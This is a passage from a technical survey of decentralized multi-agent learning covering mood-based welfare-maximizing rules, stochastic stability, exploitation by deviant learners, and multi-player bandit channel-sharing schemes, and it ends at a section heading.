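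Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, in which the agents' actions may depend on one another, as when drivers obey a traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which the learning process must include coordination if the equilibrium concept does not.

### Random search

The 2003 theorem doesn't cover agents that act at random. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, give a rule for agents that see one another's actions and remember the last two rounds. An agent repeats its action if nobody changed actions between those rounds and its own action was a best reply to the others'. Otherwise, it chooses at random. In every game with a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomizes), play reaches such an equilibrium with probability 1 and stays there. Remembering only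 one round is not enough to guarantee this in general.

No agent can recognize an equilibrium alone, because it doesn't know whether the others are satisfied. The agents use the repetition as a signal to check at the same moment, which works only if they have all adopted this convention beforehand. The search is also slow. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and if only one is an equilibrium, they need roughly a million rounds on average to play it twice in a row.

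Agents that see only their own payoffs can't run this check. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge with probability 1 to pure Nash equilibria in almost all games that have them, meaning all but a set with zero volume in the space of possible payoffs. The working paper, Babichenko (2010), shows that rules with finite memory can't meet even the weaker requirement of bringing the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria to 1.

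None of the deterministic rules covered by the 2003 theorem, and no completely uncoupled rule, is guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) summarize this literature as showing the same for all uncoupled rules, which is too broad because the two-round rule is guaranteed to reach one.

An agent that knows only its own payoffs has to try another action to find out whether it would do better. Hart and Mas-Colell noted that such agents would probably have to experiment even at an equilibrium, and every experiment interrupts the equilibrium. One solution is to accept approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small fixed amount by switching actions. Babichenko gives a completely uncoupled rule that converges to these. Another solution is to let the agents leave the desired outcome occasionally, as long as they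 spend nearly all their time there.

### A rule with two moods

Marden and colleagues took the second approach and made the highest welfare their target, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Each agent stores a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a mood, which is a label with the value "content" or "discontent". Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, with 1 itself excluded. The agents share a small number ε and a constant c at least as large as n, the number of agents. In every round:

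1. A content agent repeats its baseline action with probability 1 − ε^c. Otherwise, it experiments by choosing one of its other actions at random.
2. A discontent agent chooses among all its actions with equal probability.
3. If a content agent played its baseline action and received exactly its baseline payoff, its state stays the same.
4. In all other cases, the agent's latest action and payoff u become its baseline. It becomes (or stays) content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

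The last step applies even if the agent did nothing new, because a changed payoff then means that another agent acted differently. An unexpected gain can also make an agent discontent.

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent: A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Row agent: B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Each agent always does better by playing B, so (B, B) is the only Nash equilibrium, but (A, A) has the highest welfare. With ε = 0.01 and c = 2, an agent accepts a payoff of 0.8 with probability 0.40, a payoff of 0.5 with probability 0.10, a payoff of 0.2 with probability 0.025, and a payoff of 0 with probability 0.01.

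Suppose both agents are content at (B, B). Each experiments with probability 0.0001, so one of them does so about once in 5,000 rounds. A possible sequence from there is:

- The row agent tries A and receives 0, while the column agent's payoff jumps to 0.8. Both become discontent, which happens 60% of the time.
- Both choose at random and land on (B, A). The row agent accepts its 0.8 and becomes content. The column agent rejects its 0.
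- The row agent repeats B, and the column agent happens to choose B. The row agent's payoff drops from 0.8 to 0.2, and both end the round discontent.
- Both happen to choose A. Each accepts 0.5 with probability 0.1, so there is a 1% chance that both do. If they do, they are content at (A, A) and stay there until the next experiment.

In the third round, the column agent's discontent spread to the row agent through the payoffs. For this reason, the pair can't settle for long until both are content with the same joint action. When discontent agents try a joint action, the probability that both accept is

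ε^(1−u₁) × ε^(1−u₂) = ε^(2−W)

where W is the welfare of that joint action. This comes to 0.01 for (A, A), 0.004 for (A, B) or (B, A), and 0.0006 for (B, B). Neither agent knows the other's payoff, but multiplying the two probabilities adds the payoffs in the exponent.

### Counting rare events

A state is stochastically stable if the long-run fraction of time the agents spend in it does not shrink to zero along with ε. To find such states, theorists give each event a resistance, which is r if the event's probability shrinks like ε^r. An experiment has resistance c, and accepting a payoff of u has resistance 1 − u. An event whose probability does not shrink, such as a discontent agent's choice of a particular action, has resistance zero. Because the probabilities of successive events multiply, their resistances add.

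In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents can settle at four joint actions. Each move between states has a resistance, which is higher for less likely moves. Leaving any of the four joint actions has a resistance of 2, because a single experiment can make both agents discontent. Settling once both are discontent has a resistance of 2 − W. An outcome's score is the lowest total resistance of any set of moves that leads to it from everywhere else. For (A, A), these moves are leaving each of the other three outcomes, with a resistance of 2 each, and then settling at (A, A), with a resistance of 1.

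| Destination | Cost of leaving the other outcomes | Cost of settling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 6 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| (A, B) or (B, A) | 6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| (B, B) | 6 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Both discontent | 8 | 0 | 8.0 |

Young proved in 1993 that the stochastically stable states are those with the lowest total. Since every settled outcome is equally hard to leave, the ranking depends only on how easily the agents settle at each one, and therefore on welfare. The constant c must be large so that agents settle much faster than they experiment. If experiments were too frequent, the agents could spend most of their time discontent.

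### What the theorem assumes

Marden and colleagues prove that, in any finite game that meets one condition, a state is stochastically stable exactly when the joint action maximizes welfare, every baseline payoff is correct and every agent is content. The result assumes that all the agents follow the rule, and it describes the limit as ε goes to zero.

The condition is interdependence. Take any joint action and any group that contains some but not all of the agents. The group must be able to change the payoff of at least one agent outside it by changing its own actions. Otherwise, discontent might not spread. In a counterexample, the row agent earns 0.5 from A and 0.25 from B, whatever the column agent does:

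| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent: A | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Row agent: B | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

The best outcome is (B, B), with a welfare of 1, but the rule favors (A, A), with 0.75. The column agent's discontent can't affect the row agent, so the row agent settles on A, the better action for itself, and the column agent plays its best response. If a game splits into groups that don't affect each other at all, the rule still maximizes total welfare, because it maximizes welfare within each group.

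The climbing game is interdependent, so this rule guarantees the optimal equilibrium there, which plain Q-learners usually missed. But the agents must first rescale their payoffs, which run from −30 to 11, to between 0 and 1. If they add 30 and divide by 42, the payoffs of 11 and 7 become 0.976 and 0.881. At ε = 0.01, discontent agents are then 2.4 times as likely to accept the better equilibrium as the worse one when they try it. With a penalty of −300 and a correspondingly wider scale, the factor would be only 1.1, so although the penalty no longer misleads the agents, it still makes the good outcomes harder to tell apart.

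The agents also need more in common than the rule's name suggests. They must act in the same rounds, use the same ε and know an upper limit on the team's size to choose c. Somebody has to put their payoffs on comparable scales, or the sum they maximize has little meaning. Each combination of actions must also always produce the same payoffs. Marden and colleagues assume steady wind in their wind-farm example. In gusts, every turbine's payoff would keep departing from its baseline, which would keep making the turbine discontent.

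### Trial and error that leads to an equilibrium

*Learning by trial and error* (Young, 2009) instead uses moods to find equilibria. A content agent experiments with probability ε and adopts the new action only if its payoff rises. If its payoff changes when it has not experimented, the agent becomes "hopeful" after a rise or "watchful" after a fall, and repeats its action for one more round. If the rise lasts, the agent becomes content with the higher payoff as its baseline. If the fall lasts, it becomes discontent and chooses actions at random until it happens to become content again.

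The extra round protects an equilibrium from a single experiment. Suppose the row agent tries A at (B, B) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It receives 0 and goes back to B. The column agent's payoff rises to 0.8, so it becomes hopeful, but a round later the payoff is 0.2 again and the agent is content again. At (A, A), however, a row agent that tries B earns 0.8 and keeps playing B. The column agent's payoff stays at 0 for a second round, so it becomes discontent.

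Leaving an equilibrium for good therefore takes at least two experiments close together, while one is enough elsewhere. Young proves that in any finite interdependent game with a pure Nash equilibrium, the agents play such an equilibrium for as large a share of the time as desired if ε is small enough. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting welfare is 0.4 instead of 1. In the climbing game, either the equilibrium worth 7 or the one worth 11 satisfies the theorem. Pradelski and Young later designed a related rule that selects the equilibria with the highest welfare, and Marden and colleagues adapted their own rule from it.

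### How long the agents would have to wait

The welfare theorem describes a limit and gives no number of rounds. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with c = 2, it is possible to calculate the long-run frequencies from the rule itself:

| ε | Share of time at (A, A) | Average rounds between experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 0.0001 | 77% | 50 million |
| 0.0000005 | 90% | 2 trillion |

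A pair that starts out content at (B, B) would stay there for two trillion rounds on average, which is more than 60,000 years at one round per second. With the smallest ε in the table, two agents that start out discontent settle after about 2.4 million rounds, or four weeks. Nine times out of ten they settle on (A, A), and otherwise they get stuck on another outcome.

Larger teams wait longer because c must be at least n. Ten agents with ε = 0.01 would each experiment with probability 10⁻²⁰ per round. At a million rounds per second, the team would experiment about once every 300,000 years. Starting discontent helps less, because ten agents whose payoffs average 0.5 all accept in the same round with probability only 10⁻¹⁰. An engineer could choose a larger ε or a smaller c, but then the theorem gives no guarantee of how well the team will do.

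Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, make the same criticism of rules that need exploration to fade. They report finite-time bounds for a related method, but its agents communicate. In the basic version, every agent tries a random action in each phase and then broadcasts one bit, which is more likely to mean "content" if its payoff was high. Each agent counts how often each of its actions coincided with a unanimous "content", then commits to the action with the highest count. The welfare lost relative to the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, apart from a loss due to small experiments within each phase. They extend this guarantee to networks whose links sometimes fail.

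The bit speeds up learning because each agent can see directly from it whether the others are content. Without messages, an agent can detect a partner's discontent only when the partner's random actions change the agent's own payoff, and the whole team has to become discontent before it can try a different outcome.

### Which differences between agents matter

These theorems allow many of the capability differences that complicate simulations. An agent following the welfare-maximizing rule needs only a list of its own actions and the payoffs it receives. A strong robot with eleven force levels and a weak one with two can both follow the rule, and neither has to know that the other is different. An agent with more actions tries each one less often when it experiments, but this changes the probability only by a constant factor and leaves the power of ε unchanged. The proof adds up the agents'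 costs without assuming that they have the same payoffs or actions. The theorems do not cover differences in speed that prevent the agents from acting in the same rounds.

The learning rule can vary less between agents, because the proofs depend on how the agents' probabilities shrink relative to each other. Under the trial-and-error rule, agents may experiment at different rates, as long as these go to zero at the same speed, and may differ in how readily they become content again (Young 2008, working paper). Under the welfare-maximizing rule, an agent accepts a payoff with a probability that is a power of ε, and the exponent determines how much that payoff counts in the sum. Shah and Marden (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* that one agent with a different rule can destroy the guarantee for the whole team.

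## Theory: what happens when one agent learns by a different rule

Shah and Marden asked what happens when every agent except one, the deviant, follows the mood-based rule for maximizing welfare. The deviant may be faulty, like a wind turbine stuck at one setting, or it may have switched to a rule that serves its own interests.

### An agent that acts at random or never changes

Suppose the column agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma used above chooses its action by coin toss in every round. A row agent that has settled on A with a payoff of 0.5 keeps that payoff only until the column agent next plays B. The row agent's payoff then falls to 0, and it almost certainly becomes discontent. Playing B doesn't give it a steady payoff either, so it never stays settled.

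Shah and Marden prove that this happens in every interdependent game. As ε shrinks, the other agents spend nearly all their time discontent and choosing at random, so the team plays every joint action equally often. Plain Q-learning can do better. In the climbing game, two agents choosing at random earn −3.4 on average, but a plain Q-learner in the row position would learn that c earns an average of 1.67 against a random partner and keep playing it.

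A stubborn agent, which always plays the same action, can do harm even if that action is part of the best outcome. Suppose the row agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma always plays A. The column agent earns 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B, so in the long run it plays B. Welfare is then 0.8 instead of 1. The stubborn agent earns nothing but keeps playing A, so the column agent keeps its gain. If both agents followed the rule, the column agent's switch to B would make the row agent discontent, and the row agent's random actions would soon wipe out the column agent's gain.

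Another example has three agents. The table gives their payoffs, in order, when agent 3 plays B.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Agent 1: B | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

When all three agents follow the rule, they reach the top right cell, where welfare is 1. But if agent 3 always plays B, agent 1 earns 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1 therefore settles on B, agent 2 does best by also playing B, and welfare is only 0.2. Agent 2 can't change this, because its actions affect agent 1's payoff only when agent 3 plays A. If agent 3 followed the rule, a discontent agent 2 would act randomly and change agent 3's payoff, and agent 3 would then become discontent and sometimes try A.

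No other completely uncoupled rule can solve the problem in every interdependent game. If agent 2's payoff in the top right cell is changed from 0.9 to 0, the highest possible welfare becomes 0.2, and with agent 3 playing B, the team can reach it only if agent 1 plays B. A robust rule would therefore have to lead agent 1 to A in the original game and to B in the altered one. But agent 1 earns 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games, and a completely uncoupled rule uses no other information, so it can't lead agent 1 to different actions in the two games.

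The corresponding theorem for random agents is almost obvious, since no rule can keep play at (A, A) when the random agent plays B half the time. Shah and Marden note that a similar pair of games also rules out the more modest aim of getting the best average result for the remaining agents.

### An agent that is harder to satisfy

A self-interested deviant may need to change only one setting, the acceptance parameter b. In a more general version of the rule, an agent accepts a new payoff u with probability ε^(b(1−u)), where 0 < b ≤ 1. The original rule has b = 1. Agents with a larger b are less likely to accept a payoff below 1. With ε = 0.01, an agent accepts a payoff of 0.5 with probability 0.32 if b is 1/2, but 0.10 if b is 1.

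If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have b = 1/2, a discontent pair that tries (A, A) accepts it with probability 0.10, compared with 0.063 for (B, A). If the row agent raises its parameter to 1, these probabilities become 0.032 and 0.040, so the pair is now more likely to accept the row agent's favorite outcome. In general, if the deviant j has parameter bⱼ and the others have b, the stochastically stable joint actions are those that maximize

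(sum of the other agents' payoffs) + (bⱼ / b) × (the deviant's payoff)

The deviant's payoff therefore counts double if its parameter is twice as large as the others'. The last column of the table is for a different trick, described below.

| Joint action | Payoffs | Ordinary total | Row agent's payoff counted double | Row agent's payoff distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
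| (A, B) | 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| (B, A) | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| (B, B) | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.21 |

With double weight, the long-run outcome moves from (A, A) to (B, A). The row agent earns 0.8 instead of 0.5, and its partner's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. The parameter c, which sets how often an agent experiments, doesn't affect this ranking as long as c is at least the number of agents.

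*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) finds a similar advantage under another learning rule. Each agent forms beliefs about the others' policies, tests those beliefs, and explores more readily when it expects to earn less. If all agents explore in the same way, learning favors the equilibrium in which the worst-off agent earns the most. An agent that explores more readily than the others at the same payoff can steer the group toward equilibria in which it earns more.

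In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row agent's parameter has to be more than 5/3 times its partner's. If the partner has b = 1, the row agent can't raise its own far enough. Always playing B doesn't work either, because the partner would then also choose B and the row agent would earn only 0.2.

Shah and Marden designed another rule that gives the deviant its maximum payoff in any interdependent game when the others maximize welfare. While content, the deviant never experiments, but in each round it may spontaneously become discontent, which is much more likely when its payoff is low. With ε = 0.01 and the settings in their example, it becomes discontent in about one round in three when its payoff is 0.5, and in about one round in 840 when its payoff is 0.8. It then acts at random, which makes its partner discontent too, until the two settle again. Only (B, A) lasts, so it is the only stochastically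 stable joint action. To choose suitable settings, the deviant must know the number of agents, its own highest payoff and the smallest gap between its payoffs.

### Running the same rule on distorted payoffs

Shah and Marden prove that no completely uncoupled rule can both maximize welfare in every interdependent game and remove every agent's reason to switch rules.

The row agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can exploit any such rule by following it but feeding it false payoffs. The agent leaves 0 unchanged and replaces 0.2 with 0.01, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.8 with 0.9. Since the rule uses only actions and payoffs, both agents behave exactly as they would in a real game with the false payoffs. That game is also interdependent, because payoffs that differed before still differ, so the rule's guarantee of maximum welfare applies to it. The rule must therefore lead the agents to (B, A), the joint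 action with the highest total in the last column of the table. The row agent's true payoff there is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it had used its true payoffs.

Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, had used the same idea against uncoupled rules that converge to a Nash equilibrium. In his example, with the actions renamed, the payoffs are:

| | Column agent: X | Column agent: Y |
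|---|---|---|
| Row agent: X | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Row agent: Y | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

The row agent always does better with X, so the only equilibrium is (X, Y), where both agents earn 13. But if the row agent behaves as if its payoffs from Y were 17 and 14, play converges to (Y, X), the equilibrium of the game with those altered payoffs, because the column agent's rule doesn't take the row agent's payoffs into account. The row agent then earns 15 and the column agent 7.

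### How widespread the problem is

Shah and Marden prove that every rule fails in at least one game, but their theorems don't show how common such games are. Evidence on this comes from no-regret learning, in which an agent's average payoff approaches what the best fixed action would have earned. Under the stricter no-swap-regret condition, the agent also could not have gained by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every two-player game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player can do significantly better by abandoning no-swap-regret learning while the other continues using it.

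The deviating agent can instead commit to a fixed policy and let the learner adapt. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a player can always secure at least its Stackelberg payoff this way. This is the payoff it would get if it committed first and its opponent then played its best response.

Agents have no incentive to deviate in a common-payoff game, because they all have the same favorite outcome. Giving one agent's payoff extra weight multiplies every outcome's total payoff by the same factor, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Schipper proves that if one outcome is best for everyone, there is an uncoupled rule that reaches it and that no agent has a reason to abandon. The agents must know beforehand that they are playing such a game.

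The proof about stubborn agents doesn't apply to common-payoff games either. It relies on changing a payoff that agent 1 never sees, and with a common payoff, agent 1 would see the change. A random agent still keeps followers of the mood-based rule from settling. Other mixtures of rules can help the team. In simulations, for example, a persistent FMQ learner led plain Q-learners to the optimum.

Even many stubborn agents may do no harm if the good outcome is attractive enough. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, studied agents on a ring who choose between two conventions. An agent gets a payoff of 1 for each neighbor that shares its choice, or 1 + α if they both choose the better convention. Agents revise their choices one at a time, usually picking the convention with the higher payoff given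 their neighbors' current choices. An adversary attaches to some of these agents a stubborn agent that always chooses one of the conventions.

If α is 0.5 and each agent has one neighbor on either side, an adversary that places its supporters without knowing the network does no damage until it reaches half of the agents. With two neighbors on either side, it does no damage even if it reaches all of them.

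### Unequal learning speeds

Two agents with the same rule may still differ in their learning rates. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that repeatedly adjust a continuous action in the direction that lowers their own cost. Near a stable equilibrium, these agents still converge if every eigenvalue of I − ΓJ has a magnitude below 1, where the matrix Γ contains the learning rates and J describes how each agent's gradient changes with everyone's actions. Unequal rates change the agents' path, so they may reach a different equilibrium from the same starting point, and the slower learner tends to benefit.

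Different learning speeds can even make convergence easier. Two equally fast learners may cycle, each responding to what the other has just stopped doing. If one is much slower, the fast one has time to settle on a response before the slow one changes its behavior again. According to *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Leslie and Collins found that independent Q-learners with different learning rates avoid such cycles and converge in two-player collaboration games, among others. Robots from a single production line would need somebody to assign them different rates, and that assignment is also a prior agreement.

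In games with many steps, how much agents' learning speeds can differ may depend on how far ahead the agents look. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin and Cetiner, 2021) proves convergence for two opponents if the discount factor is below the product of the ratios of their step sizes. The more weight the players give to later rewards, the closer their learning speeds must be for this guarantee to apply.

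*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1. Each agent has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another after its partner defects. It adjusts both in the direction that most increases its average payoff against the whole population.

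When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, it reached nearly optimal cooperation. An agent gains from cooperating only if doing so makes its partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in return. At first too few agents respond that strongly, so everyone becomes less forgiving of defection. The slow learners still return cooperation after the others have stopped forgiving, and if there are enough slow learners, agents begin to gain from cooperating. These agents aren't independent learners, since they know how their payoffs depend on their strategies and see each partner's last move.

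Differences in noise, meaning how readily agents choose an inferior action, can instead make miscoordination stable. In a model in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), this happens when 55% of agents are moderately noisy and the rest are almost noise-free. If all agents are equally noisy, miscoordination is stable only at an implausibly high level of noise.

### Detecting and punishing a deviant

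Shah and Marden suggest that robustness may require communication or coordination, because completely uncoupled learners can't detect a deviant. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, give two agents a way to detect deviations. The agents first play every joint action in a fixed order and record both payoffs. They then follow a standard learning rule, and each checks whether the other's moves are consistent with it. If an agent detects a deviation, it permanently switches to the policy that holds the other's payoff as low as possible. An agent then gains nothing by deviating, provided the punishment leaves it no better off than the original rule would.

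The agents must see each other's actions and payoffs and agree on the rule and the order of exploration. If they can't see each other's payoffs, in some games no rule can limit how many times more an agent could earn by deviating. Bajaj and colleagues note that a limit may still be possible in common-interest games, where an agent's own payoff gives it information about its partner's.

Agents may also be able to detect a deviant from the interference it causes. In *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020), players share radio channels, and any who choose the same channel in the same round earn nothing. But if players see only their own rewards, a selfish player can occupy the best channel in every round. The others earn nothing whenever they try that channel, so it looks dead to them, and any rule that makes them avoid dead channels also makes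 them leave this one to the selfish player.

If players can also see collisions, they can use them to send messages, with a deliberate collision for 1 and none for 0. A selfish player can turn a 0 into a 1 by causing a collision, but it can't turn a 1 into a 0. The recipient therefore sends each message back so that the original sender can tell whether anyone has altered it. If someone has, all players begin using the better channels so often that nobody can earn as much as before. The players must agree on a code and a timetable in advance, and the collisions give them a hidden way to communicate despite the ban on messages.

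Punishment deters only agents that respond to incentives. If a robot is stuck on one action, its partners may go on punishing it indefinitely, reducing their own rewards. Brown and colleagues describe pairs of rules that instead protect an agent when its partner deviates. The two agents follow a prearranged schedule that leads to a chosen equilibrium. If one departs from it too often, the other switches permanently to a no-regret rule and then does nearly as well as its best fixed action would have done, whether its partner is selfish or broken.

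## Theory: sharing channels that each agent values differently

Radios that share a set of channels can each measure how well their own transmissions get through, but not how well the others' do. A channel that works for one radio may be useless to another that is behind a wall. Theorists call this problem a multi-player bandit, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose payouts a gambler learns by playing. In each round, every radio picks one of K channels. A radio that is alone on its channel receives a random reward, and a channel's average reward may differ from radio to radio. Radios that pick the same channel all receive nothing.

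Suppose two radios have these average rewards when alone:

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Radio 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Radio 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If each radio picks its better channel, both choose A and collide every time. Together they earn 1.6 per round with radio 1 on B and radio 2 on A, but only 1.0 if they swap channels. Both assignments are Nash equilibria, because a radio that moves to the other's channel causes a collision. If radio 1 left A to radio 2, it would lose only 0.1 and radio 2 would gain 0.7, but radio 1 has no information about radio 2's gain.

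Theorists measure performance by regret, the gap between what the best fixed assignment would earn in T rounds and what the radios earn on average:

R(T) = T × W* − E[total reward]

Here W* is the best total per round, 1.6 in the example. A pair stuck in the worse assignment has a regret of 0.6T, or 600,000 after a million rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. *Game of Thrones* (Bistritz and Leshem, 2018) proves that regret must grow at least in proportion to log T, as it does for a single learner.

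### Musical chairs

Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, consider the simpler case in which each channel is equally good for every radio. In their "musical chairs" scheme, radios can tell when they have collided, and each one follows these steps:

1. For T₀ rounds, it picks channels at random, averages its rewards from each and counts its collisions.
2. It estimates the number of radios, N, from the share q of rounds without a collision. This share should be about (1 − 1/K)^(N−1), so N ≈ 1 + log q / log(1 − 1/K).
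3. It picks at random among the N channels it rates best until it is alone on one, then stays there for good.

With ten channels and no collision in 73% of rounds, the estimate is 3.99 radios, which rounds to four. In musical chairs, the radios choose channels at random, but some earlier schemes required them to be numbered. In one scheme that *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) describes, when radio 1 aims for the k-th best channel, radio 2 aims for the next one on the list, and so on.

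With high probability, the expected regret of N radios is at most NT₀ + 2e²N², however long they run, where T₀ is the number of rounds of random choices. For four radios the second term is only 236, but the first can be large. With ten channels and a gap of just over 0.1 between the fourth and fifth best, a 95% guarantee requires a T₀ of about 144,000. To set T₀, the designer must also know a lower limit on that gap.

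When values differ, musical chairs may settle on the wrong assignment. In the example, each radio would keep whichever channel it first had to itself. Both assignments are equally likely, so the expected regret is 0.3T.

### Game of Thrones

Bistritz and Leshem's scheme can find the best assignment when values differ. It divides time into epochs, each with three phases. In epoch k:

- For c₁k^δ rounds, every radio picks channels at random and averages its rewards, leaving out collisions.
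- For c₂k^δ rounds, the radios follow a version of Marden and colleagues' mood-based rule.
- For c₃2^k rounds, each radio stays on the channel where it was most often content in recent epochs.

The original mood-based rule requires an interdependent game. This game isn't interdependent, because when two radios collide, nothing the others do can raise their payoff above zero. Bistritz and Leshem therefore never let a radio become content after a collision. They also use average rewards from the first phase as payoffs, instead of the latest rewards, so that random variation in the rewards doesn't make a content radio discontent.

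A discontent radio accepts a channel of value u with probability

(u / u_max) × ε^(u_max − u)

where u_max is the value of its favorite channel. With ε = 0.01, radio 2 always accepts A, and radio 1 accepts B 56% of the time. In the worse assignment, radio 1 always accepts A, but radio 2 accepts B only 0.5% of the time. Otherwise it soon tries A again, and the collision unsettles radio 1 too.

Because the third phase doubles in length each epoch, only about log₂T epochs fit into T rounds. Regret grows in proportion to (log T)^(1+δ), which nearly matches the lower limit because δ can be any positive number. The guarantee holds only if ε is small enough and T is large enough, and both thresholds depend on values the radios don't have in advance.

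### Sending numbers by colliding

*SIC-MMAB* (Boursier and Perchet, 2018) uses collisions to send information, again assuming that each channel is equally good for every radio. The radios first use musical chairs to spread out over all the channels. They then move through the channels in a fixed pattern. For example, radios that started on channels 2 and 5 collide after exactly seven rounds. From these collisions, each radio works out how many radios there are and its own rank among them.

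After each phase of exploration, the radios take turns reporting their rewards, again colliding deliberately to send a 1 and avoiding a collision to send a 0. Suppose a radio has earned 11 points in 15 tries on a channel. Since 11 = 1 + 2 + 8, it sends four binary digits, smallest first: collision, collision, no collision, collision. The radios then have the same data, so they reject the same channels and divide the good ones by rank.

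Regret then grows about as slowly with T as under a central controller. This result contradicted two published lower limits, which implied that decentralization multiplies regret by the number of radios. The proofs of those limits did not account for the information in collisions. But reporting adds regret that grows with the cube of the number of radios, so in a large network it can make up most of the total.

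*Multiplayer Multi-armed Bandits for Optimal Assignment in Heterogeneous Networks* (2019) applies similar signals to radios that value channels differently. Each radio reports its estimated averages, then computes the best assignment from everyone's reports. In the example, both radios would compare 1.6 with 1.0 and choose the same assignment. If two assignments tied, the radios might choose different ones and collide, so they would need a rule for breaking ties. *Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits* (2021) describes a scheme for the same setting with regret close to the lower limit for a central controller.

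Some radios see only their own rewards, so they can't tell from a zero alone whether there was a collision or a failed transmission. They can still signal by colliding repeatedly, which lowers the receiver's rewards. *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (2021) builds its protocol on these low rewards. Boursier and Perchet's version needs about log(T)/μ rounds per digit, where T is the total number of rounds and μ is the worst channel's average reward. With a million rounds and an average reward of 0.1, each digit takes about 140 rounds.

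### Playing without collisions

*Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) ruled out signalling through collisions by requiring that the radios almost certainly never collide. Avoiding collisions is hard even if each channel has the same value for every radio. Suppose radio 1 takes the best channel and radio 2 the second best, and the top two channels, A and B, are almost equally good. If radio 1's samples rank A first and radio 2's rank B first, both choose A and collide.

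The radios could instead agree that radio 1 takes A and radio 2 takes B whenever those are the best two, in either order. With three channels, this leads to a contradiction. An agreement has to cover every possible set of channel qualities and prevent collisions between radios whose estimates differ slightly. So if C replaces A among the best two, radio 2 has to stay on B while radio 1 switches to C. If A then replaces B, radio 1 stays on C and radio 2 takes A. If B finally replaces C, radio 2 stays on A and radio 1 takes B. The best two channels are A and B again, but the radios have swapped places.

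The agreement must therefore include a buffer of channel qualities in which a radio uses an inferior channel. Bubeck and colleagues choose the buffer's position at random, so any particular set of qualities is unlikely to fall inside it. Regret then grows only as √(T log T). Bubeck and Budzinski (2020) had already solved the case of two players and three channels in *Coordination without communication*.

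The radios must all put the buffer in the same place, which requires shared randomness, such as a common seed. They must also use the same complete map from estimated qualities to channels.

Liu and Sellke (2022), in *The Pareto Frontier of Instance-Dependent Guarantees in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, calculated how much radios lose when they don't signal. Let Δ be the gap in quality between the worst channel the radios should use and the best one they should leave empty. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of radios and channels, schemes with signals achieve a regret of about 1/Δ for every gap. A scheme without signals that achieves this for a gap of 0.1 must have a regret of about 10,000, instead of 1,000, in some games with a gap near 0.001, even if the radios share randomness.

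These results assume that the radios value the channels equally. If the radios' values differ and a collision doesn't change what a radio observes, no scheme can succeed in general. Suppose radio 2's values in the example were reversed, so that it got 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. Radio 1 should then use A instead of B, for a total of 1.7. But radio 1 would observe the same things in both games, so it would use B equally often in both. However often that is, the pair loses at least 0.34 per round in one of the games. Shared randomness can't help, because it contains no information about radio 2's values.

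Radio 1 must therefore get some information about those values during play. In Game of Thrones, it gets this information from collisions with a discontent radio 2. These collisions show that another radio has not settled, though they don't encode a number.

### Replacing the shared seed

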